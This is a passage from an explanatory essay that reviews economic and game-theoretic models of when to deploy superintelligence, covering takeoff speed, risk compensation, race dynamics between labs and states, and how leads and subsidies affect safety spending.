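In the 10 percent row, both waits end when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by roughly two percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and loss are about equal. When safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3 percent.

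Bostrom's 2.5 percent annual risk of death is too high for a short delay. He gets it by turning an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. About a third as many people would therefore die during a one-year delay as his model assumes, which strengthens the case for a short delay.

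Other assumptions can make the best launch date earlier or later. With an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress a year, discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old.

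A developer that fixes its launch date in advance also can't use what it learns from safety tests. Bostrom models tests in which a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails 80 percent of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They still help, because the developer can launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures.

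In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation excludes almost all the moral and practical problems by assumption, and that people would quote it to argue for going faster. Someone conceded in reply that concern for existing people might not be the right standard overall, but defended studying it as one part of a more plausible view.

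### Counting people who don't exist yet

Delay matters much less relative to extinction when we count future generations. A person who dies next year misses whatever superintelligence might have offered, but people who could be born in later centuries lose almost nothing if it arrives a year later, and they would never exist if it caused extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

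For a decision-maker who gives future lives the same weight as present ones, the main danger of delay is that something else might destroy humanity first. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) models the trade-off between this background risk and the risk of deploying AGI. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to deploy is when the rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

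The threshold for a 12-month pause changes accordingly. The next table keeps the assumption that the pause cuts cumulative hazard by 63 percent. The 0.1 percent background risk is only an illustration.

| What a year of waiting costs | Size of the cost | Full-speed risk at which the year breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's discount rate | 3% | 4.6% |
| Deaths of people now living, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | About 4% |
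| Deaths of people now living, at today's rate | 0.75% | About 1% |
| Risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1% | About 0.2% |

The effect on longer delays is just as large. If AI starts with a 50 percent risk and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and equal concern for future people, the best wait would be about 38 years, and the risk at launch would be just under 1 percent. If the background risk were 1 percent instead, the wait would be about 17 years and the risk at launch about 9 percent.

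Concern for future people doesn't always favour a long delay, because waiting also seriously endangers them if the world is already dangerous and AI could make it safer. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chance of survival by shortening that period, even if it raised the risk in the meantime.

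Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

### How safety work can invite more risk

Better safety technology makes each choice less dangerous, but it can also lead the decision-maker to choose a riskier option. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

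Suppose a developer with no rivals decides how capable a system to deploy. The chance of survival is e^(−C/W), where C is capability and W is the amount of safety work already done. A good outcome is worth C + 1, where the 1 is the value of life without advanced AI. The developer does best to raise C until the proportional gain in value, 1/(C + 1), equals the proportional loss in survival, 1/W, which happens at C = W − 1.

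With one unit of safety work, the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives. With two units it deploys one unit of capability, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. With four it deploys three, and the chance falls to 47 percent. More safety work has led to more danger, but the developer isn't making a mistake by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises each time, from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89.

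This reversal happens only if greater capability always brings more benefit. If no one can use more than three units of capability, further safety work won't lead anyone to seek more. Eight units of safety would then raise the chance of survival to 69 percent, and 30 units would raise it to 90 percent. Aviation probably followed this pattern. If aircraft had stayed as dangerous as the first prototypes, few people would have flown, so there would have been fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety improvements saved many lives because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

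Gan's model gives a milder result. When safety research becomes twice as productive, a decision-maker who controls every lab raises the share of computing power for capability research from 0.06 to 1.96 percent. The faster development offsets only part of the safety gain, so the risk still falls from 5.8 to 3.5 percent.

The strength of the effect for AI depends on how much fear of catastrophe is holding developers back. A company already going as fast as it can has little room to speed up when safety methods improve, but a new method might persuade a company to deploy a very powerful system it has been holding back. Binder warns for a similar reason that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A government can limit the effect by capping capability before the safety work is finished, so that any improvement makes the permitted systems safer instead of justifying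 stronger ones.

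## How takeoff speed changes the value of delay

In the main calculations, Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. A faster takeoff would leave less time for safety research and for noticing warnings, which usually makes delay more valuable to everyone. It would also turn a lead of a few months into a larger gap in capability, so a developer would lose more by falling behind. But fewer new competitors would have time to enter the race. Some people fear a slow takeoff more than a fast one mainly because it gives competitors more time to enter.

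### Time for safety research

Gan finds that delay is worth less in a fast takeoff, although the effect of research time on hazard would lead us to expect the opposite. At the usual rate of safety research in Gan's model, 18 months of work cuts the hazard from the final system to about 21 percent of what it would otherwise have been, while nine months cuts it only to 46 percent.

He considers a lab that spends half its computing power on capability research and slows down slightly throughout the takeoff, so that it finishes a month later. The lab reaches each new system with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer with each dangerous system. In an 18-month takeoff, the extra knowledge lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 percent and the extra exposure adds 2.6 percent, for a net reduction of 8.3 percent after rounding. In a nine-month takeoff, the knowledge lowers hazard by almost the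 same amount, 11.0 percent, but the exposure adds 6.4 percent, so the net reduction is only about 4.6 percent. In a 36-month takeoff, the net reduction is 10.4 percent.

The exposure grows mainly because Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent however long the takeoff lasts, so halving the takeoff's length doubles the average risk per month. Computing power also has less time to grow in a short takeoff, so a lab that slows down can't move through the later systems as easily. In the shorter takeoff, about 16 percent of the extra month falls in the more dangerous upper half of the capability scale, compared with 10 percent in the 18-month case.

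We could instead assume that takeoffs differ only in the speed of AI progress, so that a system of a given capability is equally dangerous in each and safety research is equally productive. We calculated the two right-hand columns below by applying Gan's equations to this case, and they do not appear in his paper.

| Full-speed takeoff | Gan: risk | Gan: value of a month | Equally dangerous systems: risk | Equally dangerous systems: value of a month |
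|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 75% | 4.6% | 89% | 9.6% |
| 18 months | 75% | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 36 months | 75% | 10.4% | 35% | 2.8% |

The result reverses. People who fear a fast takeoff usually think it would raise the total risk by leaving too little time to prepare, an assumption closer to the right-hand columns. Gan's figures suit someone who is confident about the total risk but unsure how many months it will be spread over.

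Even on Gan's assumption, a short takeoff lowers the value of a slight slowdown much more than that of a long delay or an early pause. A one-month pause at the very start is worth about 12 percent at all three takeoff lengths, largely because he assumes that a year's pause at the start brings the same benefit however long the takeoff lasts.

If a lab in a nine-month takeoff keeps slowing down, each extra month of delay is at first worth more than the one before, so judging by the first month alone would underestimate the later ones. The value of an extra month peaks when capability research has fallen to 16 percent of computing power and the takeoff lasts nearly 14 months. By then computing power has had longer to grow, so more of any further delay falls on the early, safer systems.

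A decision-maker who controlled every lab would go much further, stretching a nine-month takeoff to 63 months, an 18-month one to 69 and a 36-month one to 84. That adds 54, 51 and 48 months, so a planner who didn't know how long the takeoff would last would want roughly the same delay in each case. The remaining risk would be 9.8, 5.8 and 3.8 percent.

Competing labs would instead respond to the low value of the first month. If the commercial reward for a head start stays the same, labs in Gan's model put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research in a nine-month takeoff, 50 percent in an 18-month one and 33 percent in a 36-month one. A shorter takeoff makes them race harder, although this result also relies on the fixed 75 percent risk.

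### When to spend a delay

In the 18-month case, only about 11 percent of the hazard falls in the first year, and three quarters falls in the last three months. Even so, the delay can't simply be saved for the end, because a pause with ordinary safety research stops being worthwhile just before month 16, when staying at the same capability level becomes too dangerous.

The cut-off depends on how the lab uses its computing power during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* puts it at month 14.8 if all the computing power goes to customers, and at month 16.7 if the lab moves its capability computing into safety research.

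A slower takeoff can make a later pause more attractive. If half of early safety knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from month 2 of an 18-month takeoff to month 21 of a 36-month one. A long takeoff has many early months in which the systems are not yet very dangerous, so the lab loses little protection by waiting until its research is more relevant.

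A legal limit on risk can leave a lab little choice about when to pause. Suppose early knowledge fades in this way, safety research becomes three times as productive over an 18-month takeoff, and the government caps the hazard at 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause meets the cap only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the lab doesn't learn enough to protect the final systems, and if it starts later, the lab has already exceeded the cap.

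### Time to see a warning and act on it

A government that reviewed AI once a year could easily miss a window of ten weeks. An annual review has a one in four chance of falling within any particular three months, including the three with most of the hazard. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, such as how long a task AI can complete alone and how much AI researchers rely on AI.

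They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them revise their plans. One example is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, which would be a direct sign that the feedback that drives a fast takeoff had begun.

AI companies can best measure this automation, but a company that publishes its own figures may attract regulators or help its competitors. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies may need a joint commitment, or government help, to share the information.

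People then have to confirm the warning, agree on a response and get the labs to comply. Suppose that takes five months. The table uses Gan's equations to show how early the response has to start in order to take effect before the final stretch, which contains three quarters of the hazard. Capability runs from 0 percent at the start of the takeoff to 100 percent at the end.

| Full-speed takeoff | Length of the final stretch | Capability when the response must begin |
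|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.8 months | 9% |
| 18 months | 2.9 months | 21% |
| 36 months | 4.1 months | 28% |

If a takeoff lasts four times as long, its final stretch lasts only a little over twice as long, because progress still accelerates sharply near the end. Most of the extra time comes earlier, so people benefit from it only if they act on warnings from systems that are still fairly weak.

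Such warnings are more likely in a slow takeoff. Companies have more time to deploy imperfect systems, and small or medium-sized accidents could frighten customers and governments into demanding more safety. But people can watch a system misbehave for years without knowing how to fix it. Once they know, the industry still has to accept the solution, and standards bodies and treaty negotiators tend to work slowly. A three-year takeoff might produce plenty of evidence but end before an international agreement came into force.

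### What the same lead means at different speeds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. For a six-month lead, the next table shows how far the rival would have got by the time the leader completed the takeoff. It also shows how late a lab would finish if it paused for a year at the start and then resumed with the usual share of its computing power. The 5.2-month figure is from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and the others follow from the same equations.

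| Full-speed takeoff | Rival's capability when the leader finishes | Delay at the finish after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12% | 8.1 months |
| 18 months | 29% | 5.2 months |
| 36 months | 40% | 2.0 months |

In the nine-month takeoff, the rival has barely started when the leader finishes. A developer that gives up its lead therefore risks more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, even if it gives up the same number of months.

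A slow takeoff also gives a cautious lab more time to catch up after a pause. The lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it moves faster afterwards. But it still reaches the first milestones a year late, and a rival could take advantage of that before the lab recovers.

Catching up after a pause can also reduce risk, because the lab spends less time with the most dangerous systems. Even if safety research produced no useful knowledge, a year's pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points. Without the growth in computing power that lets the lab catch up, the same pause would only add risk. But this benefit depends on each advance being equally dangerous when the lab makes it faster. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, catching up could make the pause harmful.

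### Short races and long races

How long developers must wait for the main prize also affects whether they choose to be careful. *To regulate or not* models this with two developers who need W rounds of work to win a prize, B, and who share a smaller income, b, in every round. A safe developer pays a cost, c, each round. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. However, with probability p_r it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

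Each developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safely and then copy its opponent's previous choice. In this evolutionary model, developers tend to imitate whichever strategies have earned more, so a strategy can spread even if everyone would be better off without it.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income along the way. Two safe developers each expect half the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe developers also expect half each, but they get it s times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − p_r. Both are therefore better off being safe if

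p_r > 1 − 1/s

That condition is not enough for safety to spread, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. If it is safe, it expects half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it expects the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total, before adjusting for speed and disaster. Safe behaviour spreads only if

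p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. At any risk between them, both developers would be better off if both were safe, yet unsafe behaviour spreads. Even if cutting corners makes development only 10 percent faster, the range runs from 9 to 70 percent.

In a long race, the regular income matters more than the distant prize. Speed then matters less, and the main questions are how much safety costs and how often inspectors catch unsafe developers, who lose that round's income. The condition for both to be better off safe becomes

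(1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²) < 1 − 2c/b

where p_fo is the chance of being caught in a round. Take the paper's example of an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and unsafe work that is 1.5 times as fast, and suppose inspectors catch unsafe work half the time. Safety is then better for both only if the risk of disaster is above one third, but the payoffs favour the spread of safe behaviour even if there is no risk at all. In this situation developers can be too careful, and the paper recommends encouraging them to take more risk.

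That recommendation doesn't apply to a catastrophe that harms everyone. The model's definition of what is best leaves out the public, even in the versions where competitors share the loss.

The number of rounds also differs from the length of the takeoff. A slow takeoff resembles a long race if companies earn good money throughout, while a fast one is closer to a short race for an overwhelming final prize. Fines on current income would then work better in a slow takeoff, because in a fast one a company about to win the prize could easily afford to lose a month's sales.

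### More time, more competitors

One disadvantage of a slow takeoff, which the two-developer model leaves out, is that it gives more developers time to enter the race. AI becomes very profitable well before it reaches its final level, so investors can fund new companies and governments can start their own projects. In *To regulate or not*, adding developers to a short race widens the range of risks at which unsafe behaviour spreads against everyone's interest, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer that cuts corners and wins.

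A slow takeoff also gives the companies time to change. In a fast takeoff, persuading the leaders of a few labs to spend 10 percent more on safety might be enough. In a slow one, those labs may have become enormous companies whose executives have spent years defending every part of the budget, and someone has to persuade their newer competitors as well.

Defenders of slow takeoff reply that a fast takeoff gives companies no extra reason to be careful and only removes the time in which customers, courts and regulators could put pressure on them. Companies also want AI that stays under their control, and many employees would rather not work on something they think is dangerous. Clearer evidence of danger could strengthen all of these motives.

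A slow takeoff could also make society richer, so investors care less about a little extra profit and more about surviving to enjoy what they have. The long period of growth might also reduce the number of serious competitors, if the largest developer can use its revenue to build a lead that newcomers can't match.

Competition weakens the argument from wealth. Rich shareholders may accept lower profits, but their company can still lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Better evidence is more useful than wealth because it can persuade governments to impose the same safety costs on every company.

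The balance probably depends on how much money, time and computing power safety requires. If it adds 1 percent to the cost of development, a large group of competitors could all pay it, and the extra time and evidence would make a slow takeoff safer. If it requires several more years of testing and a hundred times the computing power, few companies would accept this voluntarily while others were free to carry on without it. Having many competitors would then be much more dangerous unless governments stepped in.

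### How long the takeoff may last

Gan, who consulted the AI Futures Project's forecasts in October 2026, reports medians of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff period and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. The forecasters therefore expect a short takeoff but give at least a 10% chance that it lasts more than three and a half years, which is longer than the slowest case Gan tests.

Forecasts of when the takeoff will begin have moved earlier. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median date for AI that automates software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had seen the length of coding tasks that AI can complete grow faster, and now estimate that it doubles about every four months instead of every five and a half.

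Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task also moved earlier by about a year and a half. Since the start and end dates moved by similar amounts, the update is a reason to prepare sooner but little evidence about whether the takeoff will be shorter.

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. In the survey Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimates are 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is a poor estimate of the takeoff period, because automating labour also requires companies to adopt the technology. But the gap suggests that many researchers expect the economy to change much more slowly than AI's abilities.

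Some people doubt that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within days or weeks. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that discoveries about the physical world require experiments, and that greater intelligence can't make every experiment finish sooner. A more intelligent researcher would waste less time on bad ideas but would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

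In his simulation, an AI chooses which ideas to test. An ordinary AI picks the best available idea 10 percent of the time and otherwise chooses at random, while a superintelligent one picks the best 90 percent of the time. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, the ordinary AI chooses a useful one 19 percent of the time and the superintelligent AI 91 percent, which makes the superintelligent AI about 4.8 times as fast. However rare useful ideas are, it is at most nine times as fast.

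When each test takes 100 times as long, even a perfect chooser needs 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4. This supports the common-sense point that slow experiments slow discovery. The limit of nine is much weaker evidence, since it comes directly from setting the two success rates at 10 and 90 percent. In the simulation, a cleverer AI also cannot design quicker experiments.

Luuk acknowledges that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. AI could therefore improve rapidly at software and at designing its successors, while taking longer to develop new drugs or machines. He also calls a takeoff fast only if it lasts between minutes and a couple of weeks, so his argument is compatible with a takeoff of 9 to 18 months.

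Requiring a lengthy authorisation for some digital steps may be one way to slow the process deliberately. In his simulation, this reduces the superintelligent AI's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8, because the superintelligent AI wastes the least time on bad ideas and so spends the largest share of its time waiting for permission.

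## How large a lead makes safety affordable

A developer eight months ahead of its only rival can spend those eight months on safety and still finish at the same time, even if the rival takes no precautions. It may be able to spend longer, because the rival would have to skip safety work to overtake it and may prefer finishing second to taking that risk.

### How much of the lead the frontrunner can spend

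In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a level of precaution from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus precaution wins, and its level of precaution is the chance that its AI turns out well. In the earlier example, the two teams knew nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Suppose instead that both know exactly how far ahead the frontrunner is.

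A safe win is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. The winner's advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is how much less a team values a rival's safe win than its own. If enmity is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a catastrophe, and if it is 0.5, a rival's safe win is worth half as much as the team's own.

If the frontrunner chooses precaution s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing less than s minus the lead. Its chance of a good outcome is then less than s − lead, and that is also the most it can expect from overtaking. If it stays behind, it expects s × (1 − winner's advantage). The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than the lead divided by the winner's advantage. Since precaution can't exceed 1, the frontrunner chooses

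safety = min(1, lead ÷ winner's advantage)

| Lead | Winner's advantage 1 | Winner's advantage 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Safety 0.3, catastrophe 70% | Safety 0.6, catastrophe 40% |
| 0.6 | Safety 0.6, catastrophe 40% | Safety 1, catastrophe 0% |

Halving the winner's advantage therefore helps as much as doubling the lead.

Suppose that full precaution takes twelve months longer than none, so that an eight-month lead equals 0.67. If the winner's advantage is 1, the frontrunner does eight months of safety work and accepts a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. If the advantage is 0.5, the frontrunner can do all twelve months. To overtake, the rival would have to do less than four months of safety work, which would leave it less than a one in three chance of a good outcome. The rival does better by letting the frontrunner win safely, which is worth one half to it.

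The frontrunner can take the extra four months only because a careless win is so dangerous in the model. In the opening example, a year of safety work only reduced the risk from 20 percent to 10. If the risk falls steadily over that year, a rival that does just under four months of work still has about an 83 percent chance of a good outcome. The rival would overtake unless the winner's advantage was below about 0.07. The frontrunner can then work on safety for only the eight months of its lead without being overtaken, which lowers the risk to about 13 percent.

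The lead usually shrinks as the number of teams grows, because some rival is more likely to be close behind the frontrunner. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). That is one third for two teams, one sixth for five and one eleventh for ten. With a winner's advantage of 1, the average chance of catastrophe rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five and 91 percent with ten, because the frontrunner has to worry about a closer rival.

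Developers can also take more precaution with the same lead if they reduce the winner's advantage. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, analyse a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away 80 percent, and companies value money given to good causes 60 percent as much as money they keep. Under the paper's formula, the promise reduces a winner's advantage of 1 to about 0.29, so a lead of 0.3 is enough for full precaution.

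Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing such a promise, especially when the competition is most dangerous. Companies often have more reason to sign when they learn each other's capabilities. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and break the promise.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information often makes competitors less careful, even though a frontrunner that knows it has a comfortable lead has less need to cut corners on safety. The table applies their formulas to two teams with a winner's advantage of 1. A wider range of capability makes skill matter more to the result and cutting corners matter less.

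| Range of capability | Neither team knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it probably needs them to win, and is more careful if it is strong. The winner is therefore reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes unlikely as the range of possible capabilities gets wider. When each team also knows the other's capability, two strong teams that discover they are close together will take risks too.

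The effect of sharing information depends on the winner's advantage. If that advantage is 0.5 and capability ranges from 0 to 1, sharing all the information reduces the risk from 56 percent to 42 percent. Losing is more tolerable with an advantage of this size, so a team that learns it is behind more often lets the frontrunner finish carefully.

In this model even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They calculate the leader's chance of winning as

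1 / (1 + e^(−m × gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two sides' capability minus precaution, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. With a gap of 0.3, the leader wins 57 percent of the time when m is 1, 86 percent when m is 6 and almost always when m is 20.

Cutting corners is less tempting when it only slightly improves the odds of winning, so a less decisive race is usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, making both sides' capabilities public reduces risk when the decisiveness parameter m is below about 6 and increases it above that. Risk is never higher when neither side knows even its own capability than when each side knows only its own.

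Competitors may race more decisively as they get closer to the goal. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build, and it greatly increased its spending on the work. If AI follows the same pattern, companies that publish safety findings and test results today may become more secretive and hurried once they can see how to reach their goal.

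Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the Cold War to illustrate the effect of information. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which now knew it was slightly behind, prioritized its own satellite program and reached orbit four months later. In the race for long-range missiles, Soviet leaders instead exaggerated their progress, hoping the Americans would give up. American planners believed they were far behind and built as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

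These cases support the model only weakly, because the paper uses them to illustrate it and does not test it on a wider set. The danger of a missile build-up also comes mainly from war, while the model is about accidents. But the missile race shows why a frontrunner can't rely on boasting to discourage its rivals. They may believe the boast and still race harder, because they don't know whether catching up is hopeless.

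The frontrunner's precautions are also less valuable if the laggard can cause a catastrophe before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version of their model in which the loser's precautions affect the outcome too. Suppose both sides' precautions matter equally, the winner's advantage is 1 and neither side knows its capability. Each then takes half as much precaution as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, because some of its effort would protect a world in which its rival wins, which it doesn't value.

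### When the frontrunner pauses and the laggard gambles

Governments are more likely to choose between a few policies than to adjust their precautions by small amounts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives two states a choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but winning that way carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, whereas a state that wins after pausing does so safely.

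The result depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage W, the harm from lost control C, and uncertainty, which determines how often the weaker state wins. Both states suffer the harm whichever one causes it, and C measures it relative to the value of a safe win. If C is 2, for example, a state would be indifferent between the status quo and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a safe win and a one-third chance of catastrophe.

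Suppose two equal states have a winner's advantage of 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If racing against a state that pauses makes victory almost certain, it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better when

0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C

which requires C to be above about 2.3. A state will therefore keep to a mutual pause if it considers catastrophe at least 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good.

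Racing becomes less tempting when the winner is somewhat uncertain. In the first case that Roussel and colleagues plot, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time, and the threshold for C falls to about 1.6. But if the rival is already racing, a state pauses only when C is above 8.9, because pausing alone gives up most of the chance of winning and leaves much of the danger in place. This second threshold rises without limit as the uncertainty shrinks.

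The thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each state wants to pause if the other does and race if the other does, so either result can last.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The figures in the next table follow from the paper's formulas for the same level of uncertainty and a winner's advantage of 1, but do not appear in the paper. Racing is worth 0.15 in the same units as the lead, so if pausing loses six months, leads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to four, eight and sixteen months.

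| Cost of lost control | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption | Subversion |
| 2.5 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the middle row, a small lead is worse than none. Equal states can keep to a mutual pause because each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. A laggard that is 0.1 behind has a 27 percent chance if both pause and a 62 percent chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses, so it races. The frontrunner would then win only 38 percent of the time if it paused, so it races too. With both racing, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent.

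With a lead of 0.2, the laggard still races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. But the frontrunner can now pause and still win 62 percent of the time. Racing would raise that to 88 percent, a gain that isn't worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe each time it wins. The overall risk of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent, all of it from the laggard.

The frontrunner pauses alone if its lead exceeds about 0.15, or six months in this example. If the lead is below about 0.07, or three months, both can keep to a mutual pause if they trust each other. Between these thresholds, both race. The thresholds depend on how harmful losing control would be and on the level of uncertainty, so they are not a forecast for AI.

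A laggard gambles less if the frontrunner's victory is less threatening. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard pauses when C is above about 1.3 if the winner's advantage is 0.5, and above 3.6 if it is 1. Eoghan Stafford and his colleagues reach similar conclusions in their models. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise one of these as showing that a larger gap increases risk when the rivals are very hostile and reduces it when they are not. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that, between moderately hostile rivals, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up.

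The case for pausing in Roussel and colleagues' model also depends on the pause removing all danger. If a mutual pause still left a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold for two equal states would rise from about 2.3 to 3.75. The 15 percent chance of catastrophe they assign to racing is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers.

The model is also of little use for judging a permanent ban, although the paper presents its results as support for a moratorium. In the model, some state always builds superintelligence, even if both pause, so a pause is just a slower and perfectly safe way to build it. The modelled race also ends as soon as one state wins, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own.

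They argue that states are becoming more worried about losing control, which would make restraint more attractive. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This shows that concern has spread, but not whether any government considers a catastrophe more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

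### Helping the frontrunner or the laggard

A government or chip supplier that wants safer AI might try to change the lead by making computing power cheaper for one developer. Helping the developer that is behind narrows the lead, though it may seem fairer. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) calculate how two developers would use the savings.

In the model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The most important variable is how quickly safety gets harder as systems improve. Suppose the odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If safety gets harder in direct proportion to performance, doubling performance with the same safety spending reduces the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

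Jensen and colleagues make one developer twice as productive as the other and halve the price of computing power for one or both of them. When safety gets moderately harder as performance rises, helping only the more productive developer gives the best result. Its lead grows, so it is under less pressure to compete and spends more on safety. Helping only the less productive developer narrows the gap and encourages both to cut corners on safety.

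If safety gets harder very quickly, subsidizing the frontrunner's computing power is still better than subsidizing the laggard's, but giving no subsidy is better than either, because the developers would use too much of the extra computing power to build more dangerous systems.

Helping the lagging developer can be safer when either developer could cause a disaster and better performance makes a system little or no harder to control. Both developers then have good reason to invest in safety, and the main danger is that a developer that is far behind becomes desperate. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more productive developer is nearly always safer.

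A small subsidy can backfire because it makes the laggard take more risks but leaves it in the competition. A large enough subsidy for one developer, even one that started behind, makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rival can't realistically compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. This holds only if the size of the prize is fixed. If better or earlier AI is valuable for its own sake, a developer with no competitors still has a reason to hurry. The calculation also leaves out what a company or country might do with such an overwhelming advantage.

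It is sometimes safer to give a modest subsidy to the less careful of two developers, because a careless developer will cut more corners to keep up than a careful one will. Subsidizing the careful developer is better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the careless one thinks safety is trivially easy.

Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model by computer for many combinations of inputs, so there may be exceptions among the combinations they didn't test. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the work, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising policy. It suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. To get the discount, a developer would have to spend some of its advantage on safety.

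### How long today's leads are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

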